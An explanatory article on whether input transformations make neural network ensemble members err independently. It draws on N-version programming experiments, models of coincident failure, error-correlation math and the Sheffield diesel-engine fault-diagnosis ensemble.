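# Input transformations in neural network ensembles, and whether the networks make independent errors

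## Why give each network in an ensemble a different version of the input?

An ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that all do the same task, plus a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. An ensemble can make fewer errors than any single member, but only if its members make errors on different inputs. However, networks that learn the same task from the same data tend to make errors on the same inputs. One way to reduce this overlap is to give each member its own version of the input. For an image, that could be a copy with higher contrast, only the edges, or a list of numbers that another network has computed from the image. An input transformation is a fixed function that changes every input before it reaches a member. Experiments are needed to determine how far such transformations separate the members' errors, and whether they ever make those errors independent.

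### Classifiers, votes and shared errors

Most of the networks discussed here are classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next) until its outputs match the known labels of a set of examples. The goal is for the network to label new examples correctly, so researchers test it on examples held back from training, called the test set. The network's test error is the share of the test set that it gets wrong.

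Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) explain in *Combining diverse neural nets* that test error is rarely zero because a limited training sample is compatible with many different functions. Training finds one that fits the sample but may differ from the intended function elsewhere. Two networks may learn different functions, and then they make errors on different inputs.

The simplest way to exploit this is a majority vote, which takes the answer that more than half of the members give. Suppose three networks label ten photographs as "cat" or "dog", and each gets three of them wrong (✗):

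| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | ✗ | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ | | |
| Network B | | ✗ | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ | |
| Network C | | | ✗ | | | ✗ | | | | ✗ |
| Majority vote | | | | | | | | | | |

Every network has a test error of 30%, and the vote makes no errors at all, because no photograph defeats two networks. Now keep the error rates and move the errors:

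| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | | | ✗ | | | ✗ | | ✗ | | |
| Network B | | | ✗ | | | ✗ | | | ✗ | |
| Network C | | | ✗ | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | |
| Majority vote | | | ✗ | | | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | |

Photographs 3, 6, 8 and 9 are coincident failures, which are inputs that two or more members get wrong. The vote gets all four wrong, so the ensemble is now worse than any of its members. With more than two labels, coincident failures can harm the vote less, since the members may choose different wrong labels. Each member has the same test error in both tables, so the difference can't be detected from individual test errors.

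Sharkey and Sharkey grade ensembles by how much their members' failures coincide. At Level 1, no two members fail on the same test input. At Level 2, some do, but the majority is always right. At Level 3, the majority is sometimes wrong, but for every input at least one member is right, so a better combining rule might still recover the answer. At Level 4, some inputs make every member fail, as photograph 3 does above. Differences inside the networks don't count on this scale. Two networks with quite different weights are equivalent in a vote if they fail on the same inputs.

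### Writing the same program many times

The word "diversity" in this sense comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the programs then run in parallel on each input, and a voter compares their results. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) traces this method to the 1970s. Sharkey and Sharkey applied the idea to neural networks, with fault diagnosis in a diesel engine as their test case.

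The reliability calculations for N-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If two such programs each fail once in a thousand runs, they should fail together once in a million runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The students were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the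 shared mistakes Knight and Leveson were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, compared the 241 values in each program's output with those of a carefully checked reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is roughly 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. A shared teacher can't explain the excess, because every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared at both universities.

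The programmers were all solving the same problem, and some made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. The same mistake did not always cause the same failures, and the cosine error made programs fail together on only eight inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also describes coincident failures from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. These faults were connected through what the programs had to compute for those particular inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who analysed the faults in detail, thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such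 failures.

The *Reply* answered Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They held that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a process close to the critics' and again found that the programs did not fail independently. The NASA experiment seems the stronger response because it tests the objection directly.

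Voting still helped. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed at an average rate of 0.0007, while a group of three voting programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often. Based on the individual failure rates, the group's rate would have been near 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. Shared failures therefore prevented most of the improvement expected in theory.

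Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. (A coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it write, run and correct code.) They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

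Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even this comparison understates the dependence, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected 115. The 17 Rust programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with about five expected under independence.

Most of the trouble came from two of the fifteen conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is far bigger than the smallest one that contains them, and the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. Agents from different vendors, writing in different languages, made this mistake. Changing the author and the language is about as much variety as N-version programming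 can provide, but it didn't make the hard part of the problem any easier.

Ron and colleagues are still positive about voting. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Some of that drop is due to one very bad program, without which the single-program mean would have been about 173. Although 68% of the groups never failed, those that did averaged about 416 failures each, against a maximum of 419, so nearly all of them failed about as badly as the worst group. That is what one would expect if two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, since voting removes only the mistakes that a single program makes.

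### One program, several inputs

Knight and Leveson suggested in 1986 that relying on chance to make programs diverse might not be effective. One alternative is to make the programs differ deliberately, for example by requiring different algorithms. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, instead kept one program and varied its input. Knight's progress report to NASA, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), contains an early version of the work in full.

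Ammann and Knight started from the observation that programs often fail only in special cases, so a slightly different input might work. Many inputs also have several equivalent forms. A sensor reading is accurate only to within some tolerance, so any value within that tolerance is equally good. If only the relative positions of some points matter, rotating the whole set gives an equivalent input. Ammann and Knight called producing such an input "re-expression". It helps when it moves the input out of a failure region, a part of the input space where the program gives wrong results.

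They proposed two ways to use it. In a retry block, the program runs once and a separate acceptance test checks the output. If it fails, the system re-expresses the input and runs the program again. In N-copy programming, several copies of the program run in parallel on differently re-expressed inputs, and the system chooses the final output by vote.

For the retry block there is a simple model. Let p be the program's failure rate. For an input on which the program fails, let Q be the chance that a re-expressed version fails too. If the acceptance test catches every wrong output, the expected failure rate after up to n retries is

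p × E[Qⁿ],

where E stands for the average over failing inputs. The catch is that Q varies from one input to the next. If Q were 0.5 for every failing input, three retries would cut failures to an eighth. If it were 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half, the average Q would be the same, but no number of retries could remove more than half of the failures.

Ammann and Knight tried the retry block on seven faults from the 1986 programs. Re-expression moved each radar point to a random spot on a small circle around its original position. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the radius of the circle was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Four of the faults disappeared with a single retry at the smallest radius. With three retries at the largest radius, the other three kept 75%, 7% and 3% of their original failure probability. The faults responded differently because of the geometry of their failure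 regions, which varied enormously in size. The researchers mapped a slice of one region by sampling it in steps of 0.2, but needed steps of a millionth for another. The retry results are best-case figures because they assume a perfect acceptance test, which is hard to obtain.

An ensemble with input transformations closely resembles N-copy programming, with two differences. First, Ammann and Knight never altered the program, whereas each member of a neural ensemble can train on its own version of the input and so learn a different function. (Transforming a single network's inputs only after training is also possible, and is much closer to what they did.) Second, re-expression has to preserve whatever the program needs, while an input transformation may discard some of it, as when a member receives only the edges of an image. That member may then be less accurate but make different errors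 from the others.

### Three kinds of transformation

Preprocessing is a transformation designed by hand, such as resizing an image, adjusting its contrast or extracting its edges. Its designer can usually say what it keeps and discards.

An autoencoder transformation is itself learned. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input at its output through a hidden layer. The hidden layer's activity recodes the input, and the ensemble member receives this recoding instead of the original.

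The third kind, a random untrained transformation, passes the input through a network or matrix with fixed random weights. This can keep much of the information in the input while arranging it quite differently, which may lead a member of the ensemble to learn a different function.

All three are easy to confuse with data augmentation, a standard technique for training a single network. Augmentation randomly flips, crops or distorts each training example, usually in a new way on every pass, and keeps the label the same, to teach the network to give the same answer for every version. An input transformation in an ensemble stays fixed for its member, typically in both training and use, and is meant to make that member's errors differ from those of the others. The same operation can serve either purpose. For example, mirroring a random half of the training images is augmentation, but training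 one member only on mirrored images, and mirroring every image it later receives, is an input transformation.

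## What would it mean for two networks to err independently, and what is it worth?

Two networks err independently if knowing that one got an input wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did not fail independently, and we have little reason to expect that networks trained on the same data will. It is therefore useful to measure how far a pair is from independence and work out how much worse the ensemble performs as a result.

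### Counting shared errors

Suppose networks A and B label the same 1,000 test images. Each gets 100 wrong, and 37 of those are the same images:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 837 | 63 |
| A wrong | 63 | 37 |

If the errors were independent, both networks would fail on about 1% of the images, which is 10 shared errors, not 37. The error correlation, r, expresses this excess on a fixed scale. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, where they compare it with nine other measures, calculate it as

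r = (both right × both wrong − only A wrong × only B wrong) / √(A right × A wrong × B right × B wrong).

In the example, this is (837 × 37 − 63 × 63) / (900 × 100) = 0.3 exactly. The correlation is 1 if the two networks fail on the same images, 0 if their errors are independent, and negative if they share fewer errors than chance would produce. In the previous section's two tables of ten photographs, the correlation between every pair of networks is −0.43 in the first table and 0.52 in the second.

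Strongly negative values are possible there only because the networks err so often. Two networks with the same error rate p that never fail together have a correlation of −p/(1 − p), which is −0.43 for an error rate of 30% but only −0.02 for an error rate of 2%. For accurate networks, zero is therefore close to the best possible correlation.

The rate of coincident failures follows from the definition. Write 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The covariance of the two networks' scores is the rate at which both are wrong minus p², and the correlation is that covariance divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

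P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p) ≈ p² + r × p,

where the approximation holds for small p. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use this formula to ask whether redundant networks could reduce the amount of test data needed to show that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver.

The p² term is the rate of coincident failures if the networks err independently, and the r × p term is the excess. The two terms are equal when r is about equal to p, so when errors are rare, even a small correlation doubles the rate. For two networks with 2% error, a correlation of 0.02 raises coincident failures from 0.04% of inputs to 0.08%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises them to 0.63%. The same correlation causes a larger relative increase for more reliable networks. If each network fails once in 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.01 makes coincident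 failures about 100 times as common as they would be under independence.

Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that B is wrong when A is wrong, which is about p + r. For accurate networks, p is small, so r is roughly the share of one network's errors that the other repeats. Making both networks more accurate does not change that share if the correlation stays the same.

### Why separately trained networks fail together

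Networks trained independently, with no contact between the training runs, do not necessarily fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and their argument works equally well for networks.

Call everything that the networks have in common a method: the architecture, the training data, the form of the input and the training procedure. Running the method again from new random weights produces a new network. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a network produced this way gets x wrong. Now train two networks separately. On any one input, the chance that both fail is θ(x)², just as independence requires. But the ensemble has to deal with many inputs, and averaging over them gives

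P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over inputs, p is the average of θ (the method's error rate), and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. Var(θ) is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the rate at which the networks fail together exceeds the rate independence predicts by exactly Var(θ).

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed, each lands tails half of the time, but both do so with a probability of 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

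A failure is thus evidence that the input is difficult. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of flight-control software, for which landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in perfect weather. If one of two such programs has just failed, the conditions are probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

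Two programs can fail together far more often than independence would predict, even when each rarely fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program has a probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time. If failures were independent, two would fail together only 0.0034% of the time, less than a hundredth as often. A low error rate is therefore no sign of independence, because a method whose few errors are concentrated on the same few inputs is about as far from independence as it could be.

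For networks from one method, equating the two formulas for coincident failures gives r = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). The denominator is the largest possible value of Var(θ), reached when either all of the networks or none of them fail on each input.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody can normally measure θ for software, because that would take a large number of separately written programs. It is easier to measure for neural networks, since a researcher can train a small one fifty times and count the failures on each input. But the model describes averages over all the networks a method might produce. A particular pair may share more or fewer errors than average, so someone who wants to rely on that pair still has to test it.

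### What a vote of three gains

Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers majority votes. For three members, the vote fails on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, and averaging over inputs gives 3E[θ²] − 2E[θ³]. If three members each have 2% error and fail independently, θ is 0.02 everywhere and the vote fails on 0.12% of inputs, about one seventeenth of a single member's error rate.

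The correlation between two members' errors determines how often those two fail together, but not how often all three do. At a correlation of 0.3, each pair fails together on 0.63% of inputs. The vote fails on 0.63% of inputs if those are the same inputs for all three pairs, and on 1.88% if they are different inputs for each pair. Eckhardt and Lee doubted, for a related reason, that a single correlation coefficient could describe a redundant system.

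A definite figure requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. A convenient one is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With a low mean and a sizeable correlation, it describes a task in which most inputs are very easy and a few are very hard. For this distribution

E[θ³] = E[θ²] × (2r + p(1 − r)) / (1 + r),

which gives the following results for members with 2% error:

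| Error correlation | Vote of three fails | Improvement over one member | Vote of very many members fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 17 times | almost never |
| 0.05 | 0.38% | 5 times | less than 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 1.29% | 1.5 times | 0.7% |

These figures assume that all members come from one method and that the vote fails on every input that two members get wrong. The second assumption is too pessimistic when there are many labels. But 0.3 is not a high correlation for neural networks. Gottschalk and colleagues measured values between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of simple image classifiers.

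The last column of the table has a floor because some inputs have a difficulty above one half. Most networks get such an input wrong, so adding members makes the vote more likely to fail on it. As the ensemble grows, the vote comes to fail on all of these inputs and almost no others. Eckhardt and Lee constructed one case in which seven members was the best number, and another in which every ensemble was worse than a single program. They considered the second case unlikely in practice.

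Large ensembles can still be worthwhile when no input is that hard. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no more than 10% of programs fail on any one input. Five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under the model it would take 17.

The harm from a correlation can look small or large depending on whether one measures the gain from voting or the failure rate that remains. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) introduces a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the gain expected under independence that a vote delivers. In the table above, it is 86% at a correlation of 0.05 and 38% at 0.3. By the same calculation, the average group of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment achieved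 about 94% of the expected gain, even though it failed about 40 times as often as independent programs would have. That result can satisfy someone who wants fewer errors, but not someone who has to guarantee a very low failure rate.

### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee's result is discouraging, but it applies only to networks from the same method. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to several methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose one network comes from method A and the other from method B, each method with its own difficulty function. Then

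P(both wrong) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The variance has become a covariance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, zero if difficulty under one method is unrelated to difficulty under the other, and negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. So in principle, two networks can do as well as they would if their errors were independent, or even better.

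Input transformations are meant to lower this covariance. Giving a member its own version of the input creates a new method, in the hope that different inputs will be hard for it. This can help when an input is hard because of its form. For example, a dark photograph may become easy once its contrast is raised. But a transformation can't help if the photograph has the wrong label or is ambiguous even to people.

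A few such inputs are enough to keep the correlation high. Suppose two members each have 2% error, and every network gets the same 1% of inputs wrong under any transformation. Even if the rest of their errors are independent, the correlation is about 0.49.

Two difficulty functions can differ on every input and still rise and fall together, so Littlewood and Miller's model allows negatively correlated failures but does not guarantee them. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, overstate the result when they apply the model to deep networks and conclude that different difficulty functions will produce negatively correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues expect the covariance to be positive in most real cases, though smaller than the variance for a single method. Using experimental data, Littlewood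 and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

A transformation may also make a member less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors. Two members with 2% error and an error correlation of 0.3 fail together on 0.63% of inputs. If a member that sees only edges replaces one of them, and it has 5% error and a correlation of 0.2 with the other, the new pair fails together on 0.71% of inputs. The correlation would have to drop below about 0.17 for the replacement to reduce joint failures.

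Littlewood and Miller proved that, all else being equal, a system that fails only if every member fails should use all the available methods and spread its members across them as evenly as possible. With five members and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. For a majority vote of three, however, Littlewood and colleagues warn that diverse methods can be worse than a single one.

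Lower pairwise correlation between networks' errors usually helps a vote, but not always. Suppose 3% of inputs are hard and fall into three equal groups. Every network from method A fails on groups 1 and 2, every network from method B on groups 2 and 3, and every network from method C on groups 1 and 3, so each network has 2% error. Three networks from A share all their errors, so their vote also has 2% error. Networks from different methods share only half of their errors, but a vote of one network from each method has 3% error, because two of the three fail on every hard input.

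### Averaging the outputs

Many ensembles average their members' outputs instead of counting votes. A classifier usually estimates the probability that each label is correct. The ensemble takes the mean of its members' estimates for each label and chooses the label with the highest mean.

Tumer and Ghosh, in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (1999), calculate how much this helps. They divide a classifier's error into two parts. The Bayes error is what even a perfect classifier would get wrong, because some inputs could belong to more than one class. The added error arises because the network's probability estimates are slightly off. This shifts the boundary between labels, and inputs between the true boundary and the shifted one get the wrong label.

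Near the true boundary, the probabilities change roughly linearly, so the added error grows with the square of the shift. If the shift has no consistent direction, the expected added error is proportional to its variance. Averaging N networks whose estimation errors are uncorrelated divides both that variance and the expected added error by N.

For correlated members, Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, give Tumer and Ghosh's general formula:

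added error of the ensemble = added error of one member × (1 + d(N − 1)) / N,

where d is the correlation between the members' estimation errors. The fraction is the usual one for the variance of an average of N equally variable, equally correlated quantities. As N grows, it approaches d:

| d | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
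| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The percentages are the share of a single member's added error that remains. At a correlation of 0.6, three members achieve two thirds of the reduction possible through averaging, and the next 97 add little. At 0.05, going from ten members to a hundred still reduces the added error substantially. Lowering d therefore matters more as an ensemble grows. The formula also works for negative d, but only down to −1/(N − 1), where the added error reaches zero, so the members of a large ensemble can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

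Ensembling can't reduce the Bayes error. If a network has 5% test error and 2 points of that are Bayes error, averaging ten members with d = 0.3 reduces only the other 3 points, so the total falls to about 3.1% rather than 1.9%. An input transformation can't reduce the Bayes error of the original input either, and one that discards information may give its member a higher Bayes error. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all members share, such as a boundary that every network puts too far to the left.

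The d in this formula measures how the errors in the probability estimates vary together. The error correlation r from the two-by-two table depends only on which answers are right and wrong, so a value of r measured on a test set can't be used as d.

Kuncheva and Whitaker also question the derivation, which assumes that a network's estimation errors for different classes are independent. They can't be, because the estimates must add up to 1, so if one is too high, at least one other must be too low. Kuncheva and Whitaker knew of no evidence on how much this matters. The formula is probably better for understanding why returns diminish than for predicting the error of a particular ensemble.

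### How much test data would show independence?

Even if two networks fail independently, the measured correlation between their failures will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n test inputs. Showing with 95% confidence that the correlation lies within c of zero therefore takes about 3.84/c² inputs, which is roughly 1,500 for a margin of 0.05 and 38,000 for a margin of 0.01.

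The margin must be smaller for networks with lower error rates. Since the excess of coincident failures is about r × p, it stays below p² only if r is below p. The test must then include about 3.84/p² inputs, which is about 9,600 for networks with 2% error and 3.84 million for networks with 0.1% error.

Engineers would like to test each network separately, assume independence, and multiply the failure rates, because showing directly that two networks fail together at a rate below p² takes many inputs. If the test finds no coincident failures, 95% confidence requires about 3/p² inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues noticed that demonstrating independence takes about the same number, so testing the networks separately saves nothing if the independence must also be demonstrated.

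They calculate that, on their most favourable assumptions, direct evidence that a self-driving car's vision system is sufficiently safer than a human driver would require 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. With two independent systems, of which only one has to work, 52 million would be enough. A correlation of 0.01 between the two systems raises that figure to 37 billion.

A small correlation between two networks' errors is hard to detect by counting the errors they share. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, two networks with 2% error each make 200 errors. They would share about four of these if they were independent, eight if the correlation were 0.02, and 63 if it were 0.3. Sharing 63 errors would be clear evidence against independence. But independent networks share eight or more errors about one time in twenty, so eight shared errors are weak evidence either way, even though a correlation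 of 0.02 doubles the true rate at which both networks fail together.

Dependence is much harder to detect on a small test set. On 500 inputs, each of these networks makes about ten errors. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors would make coincident failures about six times as common as under independence. Even so, the two networks would share no errors in roughly three out of ten such test sets, and a standard test would then not detect the dependence. That result would be a reason to collect more data, not to believe that the errors are independent.

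## What did the first experiments with autoencoders and random networks find?

In the mid-1990s Amanda Sharkey, Noel Sharkey and G. O. Chandroth, at the University of Sheffield, built an ensemble of three networks to diagnose faults in a diesel engine. One network received the raw data, another the hidden-layer activity of an autoencoder, and the third the output of a random untrained network. At most one network was wrong on each of 414 test inputs, so a majority vote was right every time. The two test sets were too small to show that the transformations had made the errors independent, and the researchers had chosen these transformations because they produced no shared errors on the larger set.

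### A ship's engine with two faults

A skilled marine engineer checks combustion by comparing a cylinder's indicator diagram, which plots the pressure inside it, with the diagram for an ideal engine. The Sheffield group wanted a network that could make this comparison on every engine cycle and give an immediate warning, because unnoticed combustion faults can quickly compound and even stop the engine.

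Their data came from MERLIN, a simulator whose results closely match those of a real engine. It produced the pressure and temperature inside a cylinder when fuel was injected too early, when it was injected too late, and when combustion was ideal. Each network had to classify examples by these three conditions. The researchers divided the data into nine training sets of 150 examples each (50 per condition) and two test sets of 314 and 100 examples. No example appeared in more than one set.

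The researchers trained networks on pressure, on temperature, and on both together. For each kind of input, they paired each of the nine training sets with each of nine sets of random starting weights, for 243 networks in all. On the first test set, the pressure networks averaged 98.33% correct, the temperature networks 98.15%, and the networks given both 98.45%. The best pressure network made two errors and the worst made ten. The average network made only about five errors, so an ensemble had little room to improve on it.

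### Which changes separated the errors

Sharkey, Sharkey and Chandroth's *Neural Nets and Diversity* (1995) named two effective ways to make networks fail on different inputs. One was to take data from two different sensors, and the other was to distort a single set of inputs with a non-linear transformation, meaning one that does more than form weighted sums. Their *Diverse neural net solutions to a fault diagnosis problem* (1996) recommended using a second sensor if there is one, and transformations if not.

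Sharkey and Sharkey give the error correlations behind this advice:

| What differed between the networks | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Training set (pressure data) | 0.17 to 0.90, average 0.54 |
| Kind of input | Three quarters within 0.05 of zero, highest 0.77 |

New starting weights made hardly any difference. The explanation Sharkey and Sharkey offer is that the training data determine which function a network learns, while the starting weights mainly affect how long training takes and whether it succeeds at all. They had some earlier evidence for this from a very small task. As Brown and colleagues describe it, the Sheffield researchers moved the initial output weights around a circle of radius 10 and trained each network on the same examples of "fuzzy XOR", a graded version of the logical rule "one or the other but not both". Some networks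 never learned the task and others took longer than average, but those that learned it made very similar errors on new inputs. (Starting weights matter more in the much larger networks of today.)

Using different sensors gave much lower correlations. Of the 81 comparisons between pressure and temperature, 68 gave a correlation within 0.05 of zero, and the highest was 0.40. The values above 0.40 all involve the combined data, which contain the other network's entire input.

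These figures compare groups of networks, not pairs of single networks. Each entry in the sensor comparison relates two groups of nine networks, trained from different starting weights, by a method based on Littlewood and Miller's model. The figures for random starts must come from groups too, because most of the published values fall between 0.947 and 1. No pressure network made more than ten errors, and two such networks cannot have a correlation between those values.

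Grouping averages out the chance differences between individual networks, so the correlation between two groups is usually further from zero than the correlation between one network from each. A value of 0.97 for random starts does not mean that two particular networks shared 97% of their errors. The gaps between the three rows are wide enough that their order is probably right.

### Building the three members

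The transformation experiment used only the pressure data, as if the engine had no temperature sensor. The three networks in the ensemble learned the same classification from the same examples, with the examples presented to each network in a different form.

The first member received the raw pressure readings. It got 99.3% of the first test set right, which is two errors in 314.

For the second member, the researchers trained an autoencoder with two layers of weights on the pressure readings and kept only the first layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum x of the readings and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A new network learned to classify the three conditions from these numbers instead of the readings. It got 98.1% right, with six errors. The autoencoder was trained without the labels, so nothing in its training favoured features that distinguish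 one fault from another.

For the third member, the researchers passed the data through an untrained network with random weights. They again trained a new classifier, this time on the network's output rather than its hidden activity. This member got 95.7% right, which corresponds to 13 or 14 errors, and the published correlations are consistent with 14. For both members, the researchers transformed the test sets the same way as the training data.

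The 22 errors fell on 22 different inputs, so whenever one member was wrong, the other two outvoted it. No two members failed together on the second test set either. Sharkey and Sharkey note that the ensemble's perfect score is 1.67 percentage points above the average pressure network. The average is a weak baseline, because anyone who wanted a single network would use the best one. Compared with the raw-data member alone, the vote corrected two errors in 314 inputs.

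Sharkey and Sharkey preferred transformations to more common ways of varying the training data. Cross-validation and bootstrapping give each member a different sample of the same examples. Smaller samples can make the members less accurate, and networks trained on different samples may still learn the same function. Boosting, which trains each new network on examples filtered by earlier ones, makes the training sets differ but needs a lot of data. A transformation keeps all 150 examples and changes their form. In this experiment, though, the network trained on randomly transformed data made seven times as many errors as the first network, which was trained on the raw data.

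### What Level 1 diversity means

The engine ensemble had no coincident failures, which puts it at Level 1, the top of Sharkey and Sharkey's four-level scale. Level 1 requires at least three members. Level 2 requires at least five, because a majority must still be right when two members fail together.

The levels are partly a guide to combining the outputs. A plain vote is enough at Levels 1 and 2, while at Level 3 it may help to weight the members or train another model to combine them. An ensemble at Level 2 or 3 may be "upwardly mobile", meaning that removing some members would raise its level. This can't happen at Level 4, because there is at least one input that every member gets wrong, and any smaller group of members would get it wrong too.

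One weakness of the scale is that a single test input can decide the level. Brown and colleagues note that an ensemble without any other coincident failure drops to Level 4 if all its members fail on one input. They suggest grading each input separately and reporting how many fall at each level. In their invented example, with 100 test inputs each, two ensembles are both at Level 4:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
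|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | 20 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Second ensemble | 55 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

A majority vote is right on the inputs at Levels 1 and 2, which number 45 for the first ensemble and 80 for the second.

The level also depends on the size of the test set. Three members with the engine ensemble's error rates and fully independent errors would fail together about once in 800 inputs. On a test set ten times the size of the first, they would stay at Level 1 only about 2% of the time. Level 1 is therefore not a test for independence, because correlated members can reach it by luck on a small test set and independent members will usually miss it on a large one.

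### Two errors, six errors and fourteen

Sharkey and Sharkey themselves observe that accurate networks are less likely to share errors, simply because they make so few. Their own ensemble is a good example. If two networks make a and b errors on 314 inputs, and chance alone decides where the errors fall, they will share a × b / 314 on average:

| Pair of members | Errors | Shared errors expected | Correlation if none shared | Correlation if one shared | Published correlation |
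|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, autoencoder | 2 and 6 | 0.04 | −0.0112 | 0.28 | −0.0306 |
| Raw data, random network | 2 and 14 | 0.09 | −0.0173 | 0.18 | −0.0173 |
| Autoencoder, random network | 6 and 14 | 0.27 | −0.0302 | 0.08 | −0.0302 |

If the members' errors were independent, we would expect about 0.4 shared errors over all three pairs, and none about two times in three. The perfect result therefore fits independence, but it does little to exclude correlated errors. If the true correlation were 0.1 for every pair, members would fail together up to five times as often as under independence, but a test set of 314 would still show no shared errors at least one time in nine.

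The small negative correlations are also no evidence that the members avoided each other's errors. When two networks share no errors on n inputs, the formula for the error correlation reduces to

r = −√(a × b / ((n − a) × (n − b))),

which is always slightly below zero. It is the lowest value that those error counts allow. The next possible value is much higher, as the table shows. If the autoencoder member had failed on just one of the two inputs that defeated the raw-data member, their correlation would have been 0.28 instead of −0.01. With so few errors, a measured correlation can't distinguish a true value of 0 from one of 0.1.

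The formula reproduces two of the three published correlations to the last digit. The third, −0.0306 for the raw data and the autoencoder, doesn't fit. It would require the autoencoder member to have made 40 errors, an accuracy of 87% instead of 98.1%. This is probably a mistake in the table, and it matters little because the paper also reports that this pair had no coincident failures.

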